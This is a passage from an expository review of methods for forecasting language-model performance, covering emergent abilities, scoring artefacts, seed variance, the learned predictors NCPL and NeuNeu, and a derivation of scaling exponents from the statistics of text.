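Scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy with two smoother measures on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. Performance still began to improve abruptly once loss fell below a threshold. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps, but that others remain under continuous measures.

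### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests have a further difficulty. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a score is calculated, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The evaluation program first takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write. It then divides this by the total probability of the available choices, and marks the question as correct if the right choice has the largest share.

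At each stage of scoring, the researchers measured how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start. After the program compared the right answer with the alternatives, only about 40% did. Converting the resulting shares into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

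The reason is that the score depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives 0.4 to the correct one of four choices is right if the others get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5. A forecast of the correct answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will be right. The Brier score, a smoother measure of error, has the same problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

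Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions does not remove these fluctuations, since moving probability between wrong answers matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. Yet Krajewski and colleagues forecast average accuracy on ARC Challenge to within 0.7 points, so average accuracy can evidently follow a regular trend within one training recipe even when individual questions do not. There is still no way to derive the average from the individual questions. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a trend for every wrong answer to every question, but the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

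### Luck near a threshold

Two runs with the same data and hyperparameters can also perform differently if their random seeds differ. The seed sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, and most ladders use one seed at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

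At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. If only one network is trained at each size, performance can therefore appear to jump wherever a successful run happens to follow an unsuccessful one, though the same sizes trained with other random seeds can show a smooth trend.

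The runs still fell into two groups when all-or-nothing scoring was replaced with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. There was also a real threshold, because highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs succeeded only in much larger networks, so a single run at each size would give a misleading estimate of how large a network has to be.

To test a larger model without training it from scratch many times, Zhao, Qin and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and output layer of each. They trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times larger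 consistently scored around or above 25%. Every copy kept most of what the original model had learned, so the experiment does not show how much full training runs of large models vary.

When runs do split into two groups, a useful forecast gives the probability of success and the score of a successful run, rather than a single score. If 30% of runs reach 80% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 24%, which no run scores. Estimating either the probability or the successful score requires several seeds at each size near the threshold, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

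### When the models have different post-training

The forecasts described so far are for models that have only had pretraining, the long initial run on general text. Most models people use have also had post-training, such as training to follow instructions or reason through problems. Developers post-train models in many ways, so models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores.

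In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast what a good developer could achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected about 7,000 models, most of them from a public leaderboard, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. At 10^24 operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

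Curves fitted to one period's models were tested on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a limited test of the curve's shape, because a line of any shape will lie above nearly all models if it is high enough. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The periods were also compared only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the test covers newer models but not larger ones.

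On mathematics, the curve kept rising, and newer models exceeded the old limit more often than intended. The likely cause is better training recipes, which the curve cannot account for because its only input is compute. A laboratory planning a run of 10^24 operations can treat the 54% as what the better recipes had achieved at that scale. Its model may score much lower if its post-training is poor, or higher if its recipe is new.

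## Neural networks trained to predict training outcomes

Choosing a formula by hand is manageable with two inputs but much harder with twenty, because settings interact. For instance, the best learning rate may depend on the batch size, and both may depend on the optimiser. With a learned predictor, researchers don't have to work out these interactions beforehand.

The idea is older than large language models. *Neural Capacitance* (Jiang, Pedapati et al., 2022) describes a 2017 method that predicted accuracy from earlier runs, using features such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and a 2020 method that learned from runs on other datasets. Open projects have since published thousands of language-model runs, which provide far more training data for such predictors.

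### From a list of settings to a loss

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang and colleagues built a predictor called NCPL by further training Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on lists of settings paired with results. Each list is a short text of field names and values. Words, such as the name of the optimiser, enter the model as ordinary tokens. A small extra network turns each number into the kind of vector the model uses for a token. A final layer converts the model's output into a single number.

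NCPL predicts a correction to the Chinchilla formula, not the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to the training run with the lowest loss for each combination of model size and amount of text. A badly tuned run therefore needs a larger correction than a well-tuned one with the same model size and amount of text. To forecast a new run's loss, the program adds NCPL's predicted correction to the formula's value.

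The runs came from two open projects. Marin compared optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying many settings. StepLaw varied only the learning rate and batch size, on models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues removed runs that diverged, became unstable or stopped early, which left 5,130. They held out the 1,109 runs of models above 430 million parameters, as well as 796 runs of smaller models whose combination of optimiser, model size and amount of text appeared in no training run. They trained their predictor on the remaining 3,225 runs.

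On the larger models, NCPL's average error was 49% lower than the Chinchilla formula's for StepLaw runs (0.0223 versus 0.0440) and 30% lower for Marin runs (0.0168 versus 0.0240). Zhang and colleagues report these reductions more cautiously, as over 40% and over 20%. Some of the test runs used ten times as much compute as any run in the training set, so NCPL can extrapolate somewhat beyond its training data, though even the largest test models were small by current standards.

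### Where NCPL's accuracy comes from

The comparison favours NCPL because the formula uses only model size and amount of text, so it gives the same forecast for every run in a sweep of learning rates, however badly some are tuned. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the formula to the best runs but tested it on all of them, so part of its error comes from poor tuning, which the formula was not designed to predict.

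They also tested other predictors and altered versions of NCPL, which helps separate the benefit of the extra inputs from that of the network. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives average errors in predicted loss for models above 430 million parameters.

| Predictor | Marin | StepLaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula | 0.0240 | 0.0440 |
| Chinchilla formula fitted separately for each optimiser | 0.0211 | – |
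| XGBoost | 0.0325 | 0.0246 |
| 135-million-parameter network trained from scratch | 0.0266 | 0.0199 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter network trained from scratch | 0.0207 | 0.0225 |
| NCPL | 0.0168 | 0.0223 |
| NCPL with numbers entered as ordinary text | 0.0217 | 0.0357 |
| NCPL predicting the loss directly | 0.1503 | 0.0988 |

On StepLaw, most of the improvement comes from the extra inputs. XGBoost achieves nearly 90% of NCPL's reduction in error, and a network less than a tenth of NCPL's size does better than NCPL. Only four quantities vary, so using a large language model helps little.

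Marin's runs are more varied, and XGBoost and the smaller network both do worse on them than the plain formula. NCPL does best, but its advantage shrinks to 20% against a formula fitted separately for each optimiser. The formula's error on Marin's smaller models is 0.0566, more than twice its error on the larger ones. A likely reason is that fewer of the large runs were badly tuned, which would leave NCPL less to correct.

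Starting from a trained language model also lowered the error on Marin, from 0.0207 to 0.0168. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model may already contain some knowledge of how training works. That is possible, but the result doesn't establish it, because trained weights can be a better starting point than random ones for many other reasons.

The formula inside NCPL has the largest effect in the table. When the network had to predict the loss directly, its error on larger models rose about ninefold on Marin and more than fourfold on StepLaw. It still ranked the Marin runs almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 instead of 0.930. The network therefore needed the formula to predict the loss accurately at sizes it had not been trained on, but hardly needed it to rank the Marin runs. NCPL is only partly opaque, because a readable fitted curve does much of the extrapolation and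 the network adjusts it for the settings that the curve leaves out.

The design also passes on the formula's errors, which is partly why NCPL's forecasts tend to be too high at about 1.07 billion parameters. A better formula might help. *Skaling* uses only model size and amount of text, and reports an average error of 0.60% on the runs that used the most compute in another collection, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) uses a model that is between a fitted curve and a large network. The model draws on theories of how networks scale and represents the whole course of optimisation, but is as lightweight as the Chinchilla formula.

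People can also use NCPL to choose settings, by predicting the loss for every combination in a grid and taking the combination with the lowest. For learning rate and batch size, Zhang and colleagues compared its choices with those of StepLaw's power law, which was designed for that purpose. On models of 537 million parameters, the two did about equally well, and NCPL's choices came within 0.25% of the lowest loss. At 1.07 billion parameters, NCPL did worse than the power law for four of the five amounts of text. With 2 billion tokens, its settings gave a loss 2.40% above the lowest, compared with 0.28% for the power law. It chose learning rates that were too high, probably because the small models in its training data did best with high ones. A predictor with a low average error can therefore still choose poor settings in one region, and the user may not find out without training models there.

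### From the start of a run to its later accuracy

Hu and colleagues built NeuNeu, a predictor that forecasts benchmark accuracy from the first 20% of a run. It has 19.5 million parameters, far fewer than NCPL, and makes a forecast in a few seconds on a laptop processor.

One of NeuNeu's inputs is a sequence of accuracies and the amounts of compute between them. If a model scored 50%, then 60% after one more unit of compute, a user can ask for its accuracy five units later by entering 50%, 1, 60%, 5. The other input is the probability that the latest checkpoint gives to each correct token in a text of 256,000 tokens. NeuNeu doesn't receive the model's size, its hyperparameters or the name of the task. Leaving these out lets one predictor work across models of different sizes, but NeuNeu then has no information about a model until its training has begun.

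NeuNeu was trained on 144 runs from DataDecide, which combined six model sizes, from 90 million to 1 billion parameters, with 24 text collections. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, giving 9,504 accuracy curves. During training, 40% of the checkpoints were randomly dropped and the gaps merged, so that NeuNeu would also learn to handle runs with missing measurements.

NeuNeu's average error across the tests was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. It was more accurate on nearly every benchmark, though the size of the gain varied. On HellaSwag its error was 0.5 points, against 4.0 for the logistic curve. On BoolQ its error was 5.3 points, slightly worse than a broken power law's. When Hu and colleagues left 13 of the 66 tasks out of NeuNeu's training, it still forecast them more accurately than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

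When Hu and colleagues removed the token probabilities and gave the network only past accuracies, it kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic curves. Adding the average token probability to the accuracies, instead of the full list of probabilities, made the forecasts worse on most benchmarks.

To express uncertainty, NeuNeu outputs five estimates for each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The estimates differ because training penalizes their errors differently. For the 90th percentile, a result one point above the estimate is penalized nine times as heavily as a result one point below, so the total penalty is lowest when about one result in ten exceeds the estimate. The 77.6% coverage mentioned earlier for the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is calculated across all forecasts, so the ranges could be too narrow for some kinds of model and too wide for others.

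Many users mainly need to know which of two runs will finish with the higher accuracy. NeuNeu predicted this correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves and about 50% for guessing. A laboratory could use these predictions to stop weaker runs early, but only after completing the first fifth of each run.

### Why the formulas did worse on unfamiliar models

The hardest tests used five Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines the attention layers of a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with recurrent layers, which process text in sequence. NeuNeu had been trained only on transformers with at most 1 billion parameters, but it had lower errors on the test models than every other method. The errors of the logistic curves and broken power laws rose about fourfold.

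In this comparison, the logistic curve's forecasts for new models were no more reliable than the neural network's, even though a person can see exactly how the curve turns loss into accuracy, and a simple curve has less freedom to fit chance patterns in the data.

The methods did not receive the same information, though. The logistic curves and broken power laws received the true loss at every future checkpoint but no accuracy scores from the test run. NeuNeu received the scores from the first 20% of the run, without any future losses. Suppose a curve fitted to DataDecide models gives an accuracy of 60% at a particular loss, and a model trained on different text scores 50% at that loss. The curve will be ten points too high even with a perfect forecast of the loss. NeuNeu's inputs include the model's early scores, so its forecasts can start from roughly the right level.

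Results from LC-PFN, the general curve extrapolator, support this explanation. It also received the first 20% of the accuracy curve, and its errors did not rise dramatically on Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, although its overall error was similar to that of the logistic curves. The opening scores probably did more than the use of a neural network to limit NeuNeu's errors when the model changed. A direct test would adjust each logistic curve to fit the first 20% of the new run and then compare its forecasts with NeuNeu's.

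Hu and colleagues' simplest baseline predicts a task's average accuracy across the training runs. A baseline that repeats the last measured accuracy would also be useful, because if many accuracy curves barely move after their first 20%, a method can have a small error just by starting from the right score.

The readable formula is useful even when it fails. Its only input is average loss, so its failure on Pythia shows that models with the same loss can have different accuracies, and an investigator can look for the reason in the text or the architecture. NeuNeu's success on the same models doesn't give an investigator a comparable place to start.

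### How the predictors did on other collections of runs

NCPL's test runs came from the same two projects as its training runs, which makes the test easier than forecasting for a laboratory with its own data and code. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL on their own collection of runs, also giving it the start of each loss curve, and scored it on their scale, where 1 is a perfect forecast. It scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep, and 0.28 on the harder test, where they held out the whole sweep.

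A sweep is a group of runs that share most of their settings, so a predictor trained on part of a sweep can predict the rest from runs with similar settings. Most of NCPL's skill in this test depended on having seen such runs in training. When every test sweep was held out of training, NCPL scored 0.43 on pretraining runs, compared with 0.66 for LC-PFN, which used the curve alone. On runs that individuals had posted online, NCPL scored -0.17, worse than repeating the last value.

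Zhao and colleagues also tested the version of NeuNeu without token probabilities. It scored 0.35 on pretraining runs, again well below LC-PFN. The order was the reverse in Hu and colleagues' tests, but those involved forecasting a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts of loss, which Hu and colleagues had not designed NeuNeu to predict.

Learned predictors can do better than this on new runs. On 129 later runs from people whose work was not in the benchmark, a method that combines many decision trees, trained on the benchmark's training runs, scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the best general-purpose language models and 0.64 for LC-PFN. The method still made its forecasts partway through each run. Its score suggests that a learned predictor does not have to be a large neural network.

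Zhang and colleagues call NCPL a proof of concept and doubt that it can handle a new dataset or architecture without further training. Their doubt makes sense given how little their runs varied. The runs used only two choices of pretraining text. None of the models had linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, or used a mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters process each token. Some optimiser settings hardly varied, and others took only a few values, so the records contain little information about the effects of values in between. Hu and colleagues had more success with an unfamiliar architecture because NeuNeu could use the start of the new run. But they say their results cover only classification tasks and might not carry over to tasks in which a model writes its answer.

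### From a prediction to an experiment

Even an opaque predictor may have learned a real pattern that nobody has explained. NCPL can forecast thousands of combinations of settings with little compute, so researchers can change one setting at a time and look for surprising effects in its forecasts. They can treat these effects as hypotheses about training and test them with new runs.

Zhang and colleagues give an example involving weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's parameters slightly at each step. For models with 520 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, NCPL predicted that high weight decay would raise the loss with the optimiser AdamW but lower it with another optimiser, Lion. The measured losses showed the same pattern. These models were larger than any in NCPL's training set, so it had extrapolated the interaction between weight decay and optimiser from smaller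 models.

This interaction was already known. Zhang and colleagues describe it as rarely noticed in one place, but as known in another, where they cite earlier papers, including one on the Marin optimiser runs that NCPL was trained on. It is still a useful example of what this kind of predictor can provide, because NCPL's predictions indicated that the best weight decay depends on the optimiser but did not explain why.

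One possible reason is that both optimisers, in their usual form, shrink each parameter at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Lion generally uses a lower learning rate, so it would need a higher weight decay to shrink the parameters by the same amount. Some of the 300-million-parameter runs that Zhang and colleagues plot fit this idea. In two Lion runs with a weight decay of 0.7 and learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.001, the products are 0.00035 and 0.0007. The products are nearly the same, 0.0004 and 0.0008, in runs with NAdamW, a close variant of AdamW, that use a weight decay of 0.1 and learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008.

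A handful of runs is too little evidence to settle whether this explanation is right. Researchers could test it by training models with AdamW at its usual learning rate and at one eighth of it, trying a range of weight decays at each and keeping everything else fixed. If Lion needs more weight decay because its learning rate is lower, AdamW's best weight decay should be roughly eight times higher at the lower learning rate. If Lion needs it for some other reason, AdamW's best value may hardly change. Recording NCPL's predictions before the experiment would also test how well it predicts the results.

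The new runs are necessary because a pattern in past records can have more than one cause. If the people who tuned Lion tended to change the batch size whenever they raised weight decay, a predictor might attribute the effect of one setting to the other. Its forecasts could be accurate for similar runs but wrong when somebody changed only the weight decay.

Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled test of this kind on general-purpose language models. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that stopped the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) from updating after step 150. The forecasters saw only an early part of each run, before the change took effect. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. A single correct guess, that the change does harm, would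 be enough to get every pair right, so GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of the size of the effect is more informative. It predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

Hu and colleagues suggest looking inside NeuNeu to find which features of the token probabilities it uses, then building those features into a better formula. One hypothesis from their results is that accuracy depends on how losses are spread across tokens as well as on their average. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, as does a model that gives half of the correct tokens 0.9 and the rest 0.28. Researchers could train pairs of models with equal average losses but different spreads, then check whether their accuracies differ as NeuNeu predicts.

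## Deriving a scaling exponent from the statistics of text

The fitted curves and learned predictors described so far estimate the effect of extra training text from past runs. Cagnetta and colleagues try to calculate it from the text itself. Their theory predicts the scaling exponent for networks that are large enough, and trained for long enough, that only more text would improve them.

### From correlations to an exponent

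A model can learn to use a distant token only if the training text contains enough examples to show that the token matters. Suppose two tokens each make up 1% of a corpus. If they were unrelated, the second would appear five places after the first at 0.01% of positions. If the pair occurs this way at 0.03% of positions, the difference of 0.02 percentage points measures the link between them at that distance.

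Cagnetta and colleagues calculated this difference for every pair in a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which makes about 67 million pairs. They reduced the results for each distance to one number, the strength of the strongest pattern in the table (in linear algebra, its largest singular value). This number falls with distance n roughly as a power law:

correlation ∝ n^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The larger β is, the faster the links fade.

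Frequencies measured in a limited amount of text contain random error. With P tokens of text, the error is about P^(−1/2), so four times as much text halves it. (P counts distinct text, however many times the network passes through it.) A correlation stands out from the error only if n^(−β) is larger than P^(−1/2), apart from a constant. The greatest distance at which this holds is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

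In the theory, n* is the longest context that a model can use after training on P tokens. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a separate theory, in which the size of the training dataset determines the best context length.

The remaining step is to work out how much a longer context helps. Information theorists call a perfect predictor's uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, the conditional entropy, written H(n) here. The theory assumes that it approaches its floor as another power law:

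H(n) − floor ∝ n^(−γ)

If the model makes good use of every token within n*, its loss is close to the conditional entropy at n*. Putting n* into the last formula gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The exponent is therefore γ/(2β). It is smaller when β is large, because each extension of the usable context takes more text, and larger when γ is large, because each extension removes more of the uncertainty.

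| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth in usable context from ten times the text | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in excess loss from ten times the text | 35% | 28% |

On TinyStories, for example, ten times as much text makes the usable context 10^(1/1.76) ≈ 3.7 times as long, which leaves 3.7^(−0.325) ≈ 65% of the excess loss. If the excess loss instead fell as the amount of text to the power −1/3, as Liu and Gore expect for any corpus, 10^(−1/3) ≈ 46% would remain.

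### Measuring β and γ

Measuring β requires only counting. For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted a line to the correlations at 15 distances between 1 and 200 tokens, and a single power law described them well. In WikiText, the correlations decay in two stages with different exponents. The researchers fitted only the short-range stage, using six distances up to 32 tokens, and ignored a local peak at around 10 tokens.

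Cagnetta and colleagues chose the short range because the usable context stays within it for the amounts of text they trained on. Their evidence is that the losses of the trained models hardly bend for contexts longer than 32 tokens. So although they measured β from the text, they relied partly on the training results to decide which part of the text's statistics to use. A forecaster could avoid this by comparing the correlations in a sample of P tokens with those in the whole corpus, to see at what distance the sample becomes too noisy. Cagnetta and colleagues make this comparison in another check.

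γ is much harder to count. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows more than 500 billion sequences of three tokens, and most longer sequences never occur twice. The researchers therefore trained networks on each corpus and read γ from their losses. A network with a 128-token window predicts some tokens from one previous token, some from two, and so on, so one trained network supplies an average loss for every context length up to 128. Each of these losses is an upper limit on the conditional entropy, because no model can beat a perfect predictor on average. As the training text grows, the losses settle towards a limit, with the shortest contexts settling soonest.

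For TinyStories, the researchers fitted γ to contexts of 1 to 16 tokens, using a network trained on the largest sample of text. For WikiText, only the shortest contexts had clearly settled, so they fitted the value of 0.265 to just three points. Three points are barely enough to estimate an error, so they calculated the error of ±0.016 from four points.

The two corpora have similar values of β, and the difference is well within the errors. If β were 0.91 for both, the predicted exponents would be 0.179 and 0.146. About three quarters of the predicted difference between TinyStories and WikiText therefore comes from γ, the constant taken from trained models.

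A related measurement suggests that the effect of distance varies little between kinds of text. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier text on prediction fades roughly in proportion to one over the distance. Across ten corpora, the decay exponent averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This influence differs from the correlation between pairs of tokens, so the result does not confirm either value of β. But if β is also similar across most corpora, a forecaster will mainly need γ to predict how the scaling exponent differs between them.

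### Testing the exponent

To test the prediction, Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate networks on samples of increasing size from each corpus. For each sample size, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes through the text, though less thoroughly for the largest samples. They also checked whether a bigger network would do better. Their basic network had 98 million parameters, and for WikiText they tried sizes up to 600 million.

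They then took the lowest loss across networks with different context windows at each sample size and fitted an exponent to these points. They expected the theory to fail once the usable context approached the length of the window, so they started with the smallest samples and repeated the fit as they added larger ones.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted range | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
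| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | – |

Every measured range overlaps the predicted one. This is a success, since nobody adjusted γ or β to make the slopes agree. The TinyStories result is stronger than the WikiText result because its prediction is more precise. The predicted ranges cover one standard error either side of the prediction, while the measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A 95% range for the WikiText prediction would run from about 0.09 to 0.19, which includes the TinyStories prediction.

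It is less clear from the measurements whether the two corpora have different exponents. When each fit uses five points, the ranges are well apart. But as the fits include more text, the middle of the range falls from 0.186 to 0.162 for TinyStories and rises from 0.144 to 0.154 for WikiText, and the ranges from the longest fits overlap. The researchers' explanation for TinyStories is plausible, because the usable context must eventually reach the limit set by the window. But the evidence for a difference then comes mainly from the smaller samples.

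### Putting the learning curves on one scale

The exponent depends only on the ratio of γ to β, so doubling both would leave the prediction unchanged. A more demanding test uses γ and β separately. For each context length, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss against the amount of training text. According to the theory, these learning curves have the same shape and differ only in scale.

On TinyStories, for instance, predicting from 16 tokens should take about 11.5 times as much text as predicting from 4 tokens to reach the same stage of learning, because 4^(2 × 0.88) ≈ 11.5. The loss at that stage should be about 64% as high, because 4^(−0.325) ≈ 0.64. When the researchers rescaled every curve in this way, the curves for each corpus nearly coincided, which physicists call a collapse.

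The researchers judged the collapse by eye. It became worse when they moved β outside its error range, or γ outside about 0.31 to 0.34 for TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 for WikiText. The collapse therefore supports the individual values as well as their ratio, although a numerical measure of the distance between the curves would make the test easier to check.

The result should also hold across architectures, because β and γ are properties of the text. On TinyStories, the researchers tested two GPT-2-style networks that encode a token's position differently and a small LLaMA-style network, and found that the values of γ from all three agreed within their errors. They also report agreement for Mamba, which processes text in sequence without attention. The WikiText experiments used only the two GPT-2 versions.

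The LLaMA-style network is an exception to the collapse. Its curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. With 0.65, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, but the network's loss fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. β is a property of the corpus, so it cannot change with the network. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the amount of text this network needs grows with distance differently from how the theory assumes, or whether the experiment covered too short a range to show the true pattern.

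### Learning quickly within the usable context

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use a token well once the text contains enough evidence that the token matters. If it learned slowly, most of its loss would come from poor use of nearby tokens, and extending the context would matter less. In the full formula, the exponent is the smaller of γ/(2β) and δ, which measures how fast the model improves within a context it can already use. If δ were 0.10, for example, the loss on TinyStories would fall with an exponent of 0.10 instead of γ/(2β).

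Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for context lengths up to 12 tokens on TinyStories. For each length, they used only runs with at least ten times as much text as the model should need, according to the theory, to start using a context that long. Any further improvement should then come from better use of the context. They tried many values for the floor on the loss, chose the one that made the remaining loss closest to a power law, and read δ from the slope. Every estimate of δ was above 0.185.

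This supports the assumption, but only for one type of network on one corpus. The result also depends on the floors, because setting a floor too high makes the remaining loss appear to fall faster, which would favour the theory.

The check also doesn't explain why the assumption holds. In *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*, slides for a Japanese study group, Nakaishi (2026) praises the derivation but points out that two facts central to it remain mysterious, namely that language models learn structure as soon as the correlations are visible and that the statistics of language follow power laws at all. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) offers a possible explanation of the second fact by deriving the decay of uncertainty from word frequencies, though Cagnetta and colleagues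 consider its model of text highly stylised.

### The missing floor

In the derivation, the power laws for uncertainty and loss both apply to what remains after subtracting a floor. In their main measurements, Cagnetta and colleagues effectively set the floor to zero. They fit γ to the whole loss at each context length, rescale the whole loss in the collapse, and fit the measured exponent to the whole loss. They estimate a floor only when checking δ.

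The choice of floor can change an exponent a lot, as in the earlier two-run example. If the loss falls from 2.00 to 1.31 when the text grows tenfold, the exponent is about 0.18 with no floor and 0.33 with a floor of 0.7.

Theory and measurement could still agree despite this, because leaving out a floor lowers both γ and the measured exponent, and by similar proportions if both come from losses of similar size. But 0.185 and 0.141 would then describe the total loss over the range tested, and the loss above the floor would fall by more than 35% and 28% for each tenfold increase in text. However, the neat collapse of the curves is some evidence that the floor is small compared with the losses in the experiments, because the rescaling would stretch a fixed floor by a different amount on each curve.

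Nobody knows whether natural language has a floor above zero (*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, 2026). Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of English text and estimated a floor of 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter. Hilberg later argued that the same data were consistent with a floor of zero, as Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy recount in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026). The power law for uncertainty in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis.

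Lufkin and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how much the loss falls when the context doubles, which cancels out the floor because it is the same before and after. If uncertainty decays with a γ of 0.325, each doubling should help about 80% as much as the one before. They tested four large Qwen and Llama models on long documents and found that the benefit of extra context follows a power law across many orders of magnitude in length. This supports the theory's assumption of a power law at much longer distances than Cagnetta and colleagues tested, but it does not check their values of γ, because the text was different.

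*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives some reason to be cautious about estimating γ from short contexts. It compares a theory of random grammars with published measurements of how loss falls as context grows. For the Qwen and Llama models, loss appeared to fall faster than a power law at first. If the same is true of WikiText, a fit to its first three points would overestimate γ for longer contexts.

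### Can γ be measured without a trained network?

Obtaining γ without a neural network would bring the theory closer to a forecast from the text alone. Cagnetta and colleagues report that infini-gram, a language model built from counts of token sequences, gives a curve that agrees with those of the trained networks. Infini-gram is the most promising way to obtain such a value, but they do not give a separate γ for it, so the size of any disagreement is unknown.

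Lufkin and colleagues also compare their values of γ with 0.23, which Takahira and colleagues obtained in 2016 by compressing text, mostly news articles, at the level of characters. Combined with the WikiText value of β, 0.23 would give an exponent of 0.12. But Lufkin and colleagues point out that the 2016 study measured how compression improves as the program processes more data while its context stays short. γ describes what happens as the context gets longer. The similarity between 0.23 and 0.265 is therefore weak support for the neural estimate.

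Lufkin and colleagues cite an estimate by Chen and colleagues that gives better support. Chen and colleagues used language models to measure how much information neighbouring stretches of text share. This quantity grew as a power law in the length of the stretches, with exponents between about 0.57 and 0.76, and its growth does not depend on the floor. If the text has the same structure at every scale, this exponent and γ add up to 1, so γ would be between about 0.24 and 0.43. Both of Cagnetta and colleagues' values fall in that range, but the range is wide enough to include many other values, and the estimate still requires trained networks.

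### How much of this is a forecast?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their prediction as having no free parameters, and they did not adjust anything to match the slope of loss against data. But they took γ from the network trained on the most text and used it to predict the slope across runs trained on less, so the test does not extrapolate to more text.

The derivation is not circular, because γ compares different context lengths within one trained network, while the exponent compares networks trained on different amounts of text, and the arithmetic doesn't force the two to be related. A genuine forecast would use γ from a medium-sized run to predict how fast the loss will fall in larger ones. This may be possible, since the estimates of γ stabilized as the amount of training text grew. The advantage over an ordinary scaling ladder would be that the exponent could be estimated from one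 well-trained network.

The laboratory would still have to train models to find the coefficient and the floor, because the theory gives only proportionalities. The theory also leaves out the effects of model size and poor tuning, which the experiments were designed to remove.

The tests differ from ordinary language models most in scale. With the largest samples, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or at most a few sentences. At the WikiText value of β, extending it from 30 tokens to 3,000 would take nearly 6,000 times as much text. The forecast would also need a different β, because the correlations in WikiText follow another power law beyond about 32 tokens. Extra text should help more than the exponent of 0.141 implies if the correlations fade more slowly there, and less if they fade faster. Cagnetta and colleagues say the most pressing open question is whether their account still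 applies to trillions of training tokens and windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

### What should change the exponent

Even with these gaps, the theory predicts the effects of interventions, which a curve fitted to one corpus cannot do. Changing the corpus should change the exponent if it changes β or γ. For example, shuffling the sentences in every article would keep most links within sentences but weaken links between sentences. The theory implies that the loss should then fall at nearly the usual rate until the usable context is longer than a typical sentence, after which extra text should help less.

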